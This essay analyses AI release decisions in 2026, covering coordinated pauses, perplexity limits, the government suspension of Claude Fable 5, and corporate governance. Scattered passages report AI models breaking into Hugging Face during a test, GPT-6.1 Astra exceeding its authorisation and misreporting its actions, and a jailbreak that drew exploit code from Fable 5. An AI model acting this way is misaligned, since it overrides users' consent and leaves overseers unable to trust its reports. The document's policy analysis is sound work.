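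The distinction also gives less support to withholding a model once people depend on it. Closing a service that hospitals already use takes something away from them, which looks more like doing harm than declining to launch it would have. Someone who accepts the distinction therefore has an extra reason to be careful before a release, when the company can still withhold the model without taking it away from people who depend on it.

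When a criminal misuses a model, the developer has supplied the means, but someone else has done the harm. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not to blame for a stabbing unless he has just heard the customer threaten someone. A developer with millions of users is in neither position. If it has 100 million users and one in a million wants to carry out a serious attack, it can be practically certain that its users include would-be attackers, probably about 100, even though it can't identify any of them.

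The most reasonable rights-based view is that this knowledge creates a duty of care. The developer should filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If it does this properly, the remaining responsibility lies with the criminal. A publisher of open weights gives up the last two measures, so it must meet the duty almost entirely before release. A consequentialist would say that reasonable care can be too little, if the remaining harm still exceeds the good, or too much, if filters block more useful work than misuse.

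None of this excuses a developer whose model does harm on its own. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly direct, since a model that exceeds its authorisation does things its user did not agree to. OpenAI could have warned customers and let them accept the risk, but it could not have obtained the agreement of outsiders whose systems the model might enter.

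### Rules shared between developers

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge would disappear if its competitors were bound too. A company with a three-month lead ends up a month behind if it pauses alone for four months, but keeps its lead if everyone pauses. Under a shared rule, developers would also have less reason to avoid tests that might reveal a dangerous ability.

Alaga and Schuett turned this idea into a scheme several years ago in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told and would pause related work. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. By July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They said that competition discouraged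 any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support developing tools to pace frontier AI development as a whole. They did not yet call for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did call for one that September. He had concluded that AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Pachocki had asked for shared safety standards six days earlier, and on 22 November he made a more specific proposal.

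| Proposal | What it would bind | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September: embedded evaluators | Each company's safety practices, including how it trains models | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Amodei, September: coordination among democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The same evaluators, with government support |
| Amodei, September: global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Not settled; he calls verification a serious challenge |
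| Pachocki, September: mandated safety bars | Continued development of more capable models | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies |
| Pachocki, November: common limits | Models beyond an agreed level of ability, until monitoring improves | Not settled; he wants common standards for evaluation and transparency |
| Amodei, November: legislation | Training, internal use and release | Independent testers, embedded evaluators and a government able to block models |

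Most of these proposals concern how fast companies build models rather than whether they release them. A company could obey a limit on development and still release every model under that limit without filters. Elon Musk, by contrast, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would widen the gap between what companies have internally and what the public can use.

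Embedded evaluators are the most practical of the measures, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let them in. Amodei, quoted by The Indian Express, says they can check whether companies follow the practices "they claim to be following". A company that claims to do little would pass easily, so evaluators can't replace common standards. Amodei admits that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government help.

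Pachocki's November proposal comes closest to a numerical rule. He suggests basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *N* tokens that actually come next, its average loss is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

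GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be and does not propose this range as the limit. He did not set a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

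A number like this is attractive because people can't easily argue it down on launch day. But Exame points out that each laboratory uses different data, so their figures are not comparable, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. A company could therefore stop at the limit and still improve its model through later training. Perplexity would also not have revealed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, which concerned how the model used its abilities. Pachocki recognises some of these problems and wants to combine several measures.

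Developers would also need to agree on what would allow them to pass the limit. One of Pachocki's examples is finding an alternative to monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In *An Alien Mind* he had reported that OpenAI could rely on such monitoring less and less. Somebody would have to decide whether the alternative worked, and a company waiting to train its next model would be a poor judge. Sam Altman, who backed the proposal, wants developers to agree on how to evaluate and attack one another's arguments that a model is safe, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

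Outsiders doubt that companies will bind themselves tightly enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this by calling for laws, including safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. thezvi supports audited risk reports but doesn't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions.

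Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban would avoid the argument over when companies may pass a limit. But legislators would still have to define which systems are too powerful for people to control, and regulators would have to recognise one before a company finished building it.

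## Prudence about political and social effects

Governments, rivals and the public decide how to respond to the rules a company chooses. A release that seems right in theory can turn out badly because the developer misjudged those responses. Political prudence is the traditional name for skill at judging them.

### Aristotle, Burke and Weber

Aristotle thought that practical wisdom was the same ability whether a person used it to run a life well or to run a city well. His example of someone with practical wisdom was Pericles, the leader of Athens, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

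In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke refused to congratulate the French on their liberty until he knew what they would do with it. He argued that circumstances make a political principle beneficial or harmful, and asked whether he should also congratulate a highwayman who had recovered his natural rights by breaking out of prison. Whether openness in AI is beneficial or harmful also depends on circumstances. Openness was a reason to publish both GPT-2 and GLM-5.3, but GPT-2 could write fake news stories, whereas GLM-5.3 can build a working cyberattack.

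In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right in itself and leaves the results to God or to other people. Weber's example was a revolutionary whose strike provokes a crackdown on the workers he meant to help, and who blames the crackdown on the world's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those caused by other people's ordinary failings.

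Weber's ethic of conviction and his ethic of responsibility can each support either releasing or withholding a model. A laboratory acts on conviction if it withholds a model to avoid guilt, without considering what its rivals will do. It also acts on conviction if it publishes the weights because it believes knowledge should be free, and blames criminals for any harm that follows. Weber thought a politician needed a cause as well as a sense of responsibility, and he admired the person who has weighed the results and at some point still says, "I can do no other."

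A complete calculation of harms and benefits would already include other people's reactions, since they are consequences too, but actual calculations often leave them out. The model of pre-release by Landolt and colleagues, for example, has an attacker and a defender but no government that might shut the service down. A prudent developer doesn't add a new value to the sum, but does ask who will react, how, and whether the company can keep to its chosen course under pressure. If strict filters prevent 5 units of harm a month but the company will abandon them after three months of complaints, they will prevent 15 units in total, rather than the 60 expected over a year in the launch plan.

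### June 2026

Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Other officials were meanwhile working with Anthropic on a policy for models like Claude Mythos Preview. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the signing over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

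Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government would help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed out that it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

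Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive under its export-control powers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

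The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, after the directive. Officials who learned of a jailbreak three days after launch could reasonably wonder whether the safeguards had other gaps.

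David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, soon signalled that the block might be temporary, and InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

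OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and the company had told officials who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release, but it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral.

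### What a prudent developer could have foreseen

OpenAI had the easiest prediction to make. The government had shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier, so OpenAI could expect officials to take an interest in GPT-5.6. Anthropic could also foresee the order of 2 June. By its own account, it had worked with the government on the approach for the ten weeks to 30 June, so that work began in about 21 April. Even a well-informed company could not have been sure whether the review would last 90 days or 30, because the length changed in the final weeks.

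The 12 June directive was much harder to predict. Anthropic had said at launch that no model could fully resist jailbreaks, and the Pentagon dispute had shown that the administration would use national security powers against the company. Anthropic could therefore have expected a clash with officials over a jailbreak, but it had little reason to expect a ban based on nationality ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

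A developer can prepare for a kind of event without knowing what form it will take. Before the launch, Anthropic could have agreed with officials how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify a shutdown. It began drafting such a standard only afterwards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials made those requests before 12 June, Anthropic had a direct warning.

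Anthropic's release decisions did not necessarily cause the government's actions. Mythos Preview plausibly hastened the June order, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar cyber abilities, and officials would have had to deal with such models soon anyway. Nobody could have reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 if Anthropic had not released it. But the directive also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so keeping a model from the public does not guarantee that the government won't intervene.

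Some foreseeable reactions are not worth avoiding. Suppose a 30-day government review would have prevented the 19-day shutdown. If every lost day counts the same, the review is the worse choice even when the shutdown is certain. But a sudden withdrawal hurts people who already depend on the model, so each day of it probably does more harm than a day's delay before launch. If the shutdown had a 50% chance, the review would be worthwhile only if a day of withdrawal did more than 30 / (0.5 × 19) ≈ 3.2 times as much harm as a day of delay. If the chance were 20%, a day of withdrawal would have to do more than 7.9 times as much harm. A real review would also protect the company less reliably than this example assumes. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the Commerce Department still issued its directive.

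Weber's standard applies to officials too. A ban on foreign users also cut off American security teams, which officials could have foreseen by asking Anthropic whether it could tell foreign users from American ones.

### Who gains power when access is restricted

The June actions made some people more worried about the restrictions than about the models. The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy institute, published the fullest case for this view on 29 June. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and limited releases leave control of AI with a few companies and US agencies while the computer systems that attackers exploit stay weak. Money and attention go into guarding the model when they could go into repairing software. The administration had proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for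 2027.

The Stimson Center's best example of a company's power over its users is a small one involving Anthropic. When Fable 5 received a request that looked like attempted distillation, the service switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 without telling the user, though it did disclose switches made for other reasons. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading people and hampering open research. The company apologised and made these switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. Critics could force the change because they noticed the practice, and a better-hidden restriction might have lasted much longer.

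The essay is less reliable on government power, because it describes the cybersecurity clearinghouse in the June order as a body that screens AI models. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and the order leaves the review of models voluntary. The essay also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, so the dispute is mostly about how a temporary restriction ends and who can end it.

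This worry predates the models of 2026. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) opposed proposals to license the development of frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, any more than they can for a computer or a pen, so a regulator that insists on such a guarantee will confine the public to a narrow service. The few people with full access would then gain an enormous advantage, and anyone who wants power would have a reason to steal the weights or get a job at the companies or agencies that control them. Howard feared that these groups could become more powerful than any state.

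He accepted that "Bad Guys" would also use open models, but thought that most people would use them to create and protect. Even if most people are decent, open models could still do more harm than good, because one attacker can damage thousands of organisations, while each defender mostly protects one. Open access also helps the already powerful. A hostile government can run published weights on far more hardware than a local newspaper can, and it has staff who know how to use them.

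Howard also argued that regulators should leave development alone because a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The incident is consistent with his premise, since someone was in a sense using the models, but it undermines his conclusion that development needs no oversight. His fear of unequal access seems better founded after three years, since companies now keep back models that are much more capable than any the public can use.

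Both sides describe dangers that would be hard to reverse. Companies that gain lasting control over a technology can use that control to resist later rules, and criminals who have downloaded a model will keep it. A prudent developer that restricts access would therefore also try to limit its own power. It could publish its criteria for access, let rejected applicants appeal, and set a date when the restriction expires unless the company gives new reasons for it. These measures have few drawbacks compared with opening the weights, and they don't help attackers.

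### Foreign users and small defenders

The directive of 12 June sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. It barred a Canadian engineer repairing hospital software in Boston but would not in itself have barred an American criminal. Access was also restored along national lines. When American organisations regained Mythos 5, the programme's foreign partners did not, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

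A consequentialist who counts everyone equally considers an attack on a hospital in Lagos as bad as one in Ohio. Even an official who cares only about Americans has reason to help foreign defenders, because people everywhere use the same browsers and operating systems, and a repair made in Tokyo protects users in Texas. The best argument for excluding foreign organisations is that a government can investigate and prosecute people at home more easily than people abroad, and that hostile states would pose as ordinary customers. This argument supports careful checks on foreign organisations much more strongly than excluding all of them.

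Unequal access also affects which models other countries choose. The Stimson Center argues that the June controls showed foreign governments that the United States could cut them off at will, and that they may turn to Chinese models in response. If many did, Washington would lose influence over how people use AI, and keeping that influence was part of the reason for the controls. This is a prediction, and the Stimson Center doesn't report how many countries have switched. Countries might also decide that a Chinese supplier could cut them off just as easily, although they could keep any open weights they had downloaded.

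By mid-October outsiders still couldn't read the framework that the order called for. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unknown whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Americans would lose information too, since Britain's AI Security Institute supplied much of the independent evidence about Mythos Preview.

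Small defenders are at a disadvantage in every country. The June order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". But this help depended on available funds, and the first group to get GPT-5.6 had about 20 members, while the first to get the restored Mythos 5 had a little over 100. A restricted model's price can also exclude people. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a quarter of what Glasswing's participants were to pay for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. OpenAI says Sol came close to Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing test with a third of the output tokens, which would make the same work cost about a twelfth as much.

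Most small defenders don't need direct access, though. A rural hospital seldom writes its own software and may have nobody who could act on a list of flaws. A developer that can give access to either 50 more hospitals or 50 more makers of hospital software should usually choose the software makers, provided their patches reach the hospitals.

### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

A company that withholds a model also tells the public that the model is dangerous, and people will remember how the warning turned out. Anthropic said in April that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model like Mythos, and it had a public version on sale by June. Altman dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport coined the phrase "doom trolling" for companies that publish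 alarming forecasts about their own products. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may catch fire and that it can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist.

False alarms are not in themselves a sign of bad judgement. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that people usually have good reason to warn of a very bad event while its probability is still low. Suppose a warning does 1 unit of harm, and a true warning prevents 100 units of harm if everyone heeds it. Giving the warning is then worthwhile whenever the danger has more than a 1% chance of being real. Someone who warns of 20 separate dangers, each with a 5% chance, should expect to be wrong about 19 of them.

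The loss of credibility can still outweigh the benefit. If 5% of the remaining audience stops listening after each of 19 false alarms, only 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38% will heed the true warning that follows. The 20 warnings then lose 20 units and save 38, so they were worth giving. If 10% stop listening each time, only 14% will heed the true warning, and the warnings lose more than they save. A company can slow the loss of credibility by attaching a probability to each warning, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-2, and by explaining what would lead it to withdraw the warning.

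American polls from 2026 provide little evidence that the public has stopped worrying about AI. The table uses figures from Gallup (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
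| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% in August, 39% in September |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% in September, little changed since March |
| Quinnipiac | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% in September |
| Quinnipiac | They have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% in September |

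The monthly rise in the Reuters/Ipsos figure could be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the change has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Gallup's rise is larger, but it only returns opinion to its 2023 level. The polls also don't show how much the warnings contributed, since people were also reading about AI agents that had broken into another company's systems.

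A May poll by a political strategy firm, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), suggests that people can believe a warning and distrust the person who gives it. Many respondents took Elon Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. If a developer withholds a model and later declares it safe, the public may likewise accept the first announcement and reject the second.

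Amodei denies that warnings are the main cause of the distrust. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he describes a crisis of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes the fear of AI as largely American, citing a 2025 Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. This comparison doesn't settle whether warnings are the main cause, because the two countries differ in much more than what their technology executives say.

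A company's valuation is a poor measure of whether the public finds its warnings credible. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, only weeks after the company had called its best model too dangerous to sell. Investors may have believed the warning and taken it as evidence of a very capable product, and shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

If people don't trust the companies, somebody else has to vouch for a model, and in the United States the obvious candidate was the government's testing centre, formerly called CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others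 thought that being closer to the president might bring it money and attention. A developer that relied on the centre's approval to reassure the public would also be risking its own reputation.

### Too vague, or too convenient

Critics of prudence complain that it rules nothing out. Two advisers may disagree about whether it is prudent to release a model before the government tightens its rules or to wait for those rules, without either making an obvious mistake. Burke's attention to circumstances also tends to favour whoever is already in charge, since some circumstances always support keeping existing arrangements.

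Immanuel Kant had a harsher objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He contrasted the moral politician, who fits prudence to morality, with the political moralist, who fits morality to a statesman's advantage and whose maxims include acting first and finding the excuse later. A company can easily fit morality to its own advantage too. Bove notes that Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the government while it was preparing to list its shares, when open hostility from the White House could have upset its plans. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the cooperation came from good judgement about safety, self-interest or both.

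Defenders of prudence can point out that rules need judgement too. OpenAI, for example, had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can avoid prudence, but people still need tests that a bad decision could fail, so that they can tell good judgement from an excuse.

### Tests that a decision could fail

Kant proposed a test in the same essay, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it would work only while the principle behind it stayed secret. Anthropic's hidden switching of models for distillation requests did badly on this test, since the company gave up the secrecy as soon as users objected. The directive of 12 June also did badly, because even Anthropic could not learn the specific concern from the letter. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House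 had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it.

Some secrets are legitimate, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that a government keeping information secret should at least disclose that decision, so that citizens can dispute the reasons. Anthropic met this standard in April by announcing that it was withholding most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found and explaining why. OpenAI partly met it in June. It did not name the partners who received GPT-5.6, but it disclosed that the government had asked for the restriction.

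Kant saw that his test can show that a plan is unjust but not that it is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan without endangering it. Similarly, a company with a long lead over its rivals might lose very little by admitting that it was keeping its best model for itself.

Another test is to ask what would happen if everyone in the same position acted on the same reason. Anthropic used this test against the 12 June directive, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything. The argument works if narrow jailbreaks are harmless. Someone who thinks they are dangerous could accept that the standard would stop all releases and still defend it, so the test shows where the two sides disagree but doesn't settle who is right. Developers should also apply the test to themselves. A company that releases a model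 early because stricter rules are coming should ask whether it would accept that reason from a competitor.

Weber's ethic of responsibility suggests that a developer should write down, before it decides, which reactions it expects from the government, its rivals and the public, and how likely it thinks each one is. OpenAI made a simple forecast of this kind in its June announcement, when it said the limited launch would lead to broad availability "in the coming weeks", and GPT-5.6 did become available in July. If a company published many such forecasts, outsiders could check its record.

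Dates make excuses harder in the same way, because anyone can see whether a company has missed a deadline but not whether it has broken a promise to act prudently. On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord on AI in September agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though, and a company could meet both dates with a weak auditor and undemanding controls.

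## When the decider is a private firm

The day after OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026) praised the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. But he called it negligent and naive to rely on any private company to judge whether each new model is safe enough for the public.

Both views can be right. Someone might invest your savings well without having the right to touch them. Similarly, a company may reason well about consequences but have no right to decide for the people it puts at risk, while a body with that right may reason badly. Poor reasoning and a lack of authority need different remedies, so it helps to examine them separately, beginning with how far anyone can trust a company's reasoning.

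### How self-interest enters

A company that delays releasing a model also delays earning from it, and may lose customers. Jackson reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI announced its delay. He expects the companies that are behind, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, to have the strongest reasons to ignore safety concerns. Losing one large customer can also hurt more than losing many small ones. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

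Self-interest can distort a decision even if everyone in the company is honest, because the company receives only a fraction *a* of the good *G* that a release does and bears only a fraction *k* of the harm *D*. It gains from releasing whenever *aG* > *kD*. If *a* is 10% and *k* is 2%, it gains from releases that do up to five times as much harm as good. If the percentages are reversed, it gains only when the good is more than five times the harm, so it will withhold many models that people would be better off having.

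The second case is plausible. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations to society. If AI companies capture as little, and customers blame them for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, they may be too cautious about those harms. In a catastrophe, *k* is much smaller, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The same company could therefore also be too careless about risks such as pandemics.

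Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic's commercial success follows from safety because businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His argument is plausible for faults that hurt customers. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI's decision to withhold it is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that served every customer well but also helped a few of them attack hospitals.

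Critics also look for bias in how companies treat their own safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* mentions an allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated "high" risk in cybersecurity but deployed without certain safeguards that some people thought its own framework required at that level. The framework's wording is loose enough to support either view of whether this was a breach, which is a reason to have someone other than the company interpret it.

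*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accuses Anthropic of loosening its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 after the company replaced some quantitative limits with qualitative ones, and to 1.7 a year later. The lower scores are better evidence of loosening than the valuations are, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any change to the policy, even a stricter one, would have come at a higher valuation than the last.

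### Was the warning about Mythos marketing?

A company can also profit from withholding a model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds that both had "elements of a publicity stunt". A company whose model is ahead of its rivals' has little to lose by creating excitement while it prepares a commercial version. Anthropic also had investors to impress. Semafor had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was hiring lawyers to work on a possible share listing, and the company filed a confidential draft prospectus less than eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement.

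The announcement was hard to check, which made the suspicion easier to hold. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier complains that the public saw only a selection of spectacular successes. Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws in sound code, which similar models often do. He adds that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But finding a flaw is easier once somebody has announced where it is, so Aisle's result does not show that those models would have found the flaws on their own.

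The best evidence against the suspicion came from outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute found the model unusually good at attacking simulated networks, and Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws with its help. Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model to defensive work. A company interested only in attention could have announced the danger and then sold the model to any business willing to pay a high price. Amodei thinks the delay lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead, though he would be expected to stress how much the company gave up by being cautious.

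It is less clear whether a company benefits from alarming investors. Jackson saw signs that by September investors were reacting badly to talk of dangerous models, and thought OpenAI must have known this when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. But in May, investors had valued Anthropic very highly despite the warning about Mythos.

The danger can be real even if the company welcomed the publicity. The outside tests are evidence only about the danger, but they give people good reason to accept the April decision whatever the company's motives were. Motives matter more for the next warning, because a company that warns partly to get attention may keep quiet about a danger that would make it look incompetent, such as a model escaping from the company's own test environment.

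A different suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. The evidence is circumstantial. The model was expensive to use, and Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports an April agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and agreements made between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI.

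A company that expects to grow will sign such agreements whether or not it is short of machines today. A shortage would also explain a waiting list or a higher price better than it explains a ban on offensive use. Anthropic opened a model of the same class to the public in June, when SpaceXAI still had months of deliveries to make. Some new capacity may have arrived by then, so either new filters or new machines could explain the timing. The $100 million in free credits for partners doesn't resolve the question either, since it was only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. Anthropic could answer the suspicion by publishing how much spare capacity it had in April. Even if it had very little, it may have had two reasons for the decision, each sufficient on its own.

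### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, explains that Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

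The public benefit corporation form mainly gives directors more freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors would have had to accept his offer even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum, because it was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can withhold a profitable model without betraying its shareholders.

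The law does much less to make directors withhold a dangerous model. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares. A hospital that criminals attack with Claude's help is affected by the company's conduct, but it can't sue the directors for failing to balance its interests against profit.

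OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it pledged to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' profits, in questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people made the decision and checked it.

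### What the share listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its five classes of shares separate ownership from control.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
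| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, with little other say |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |

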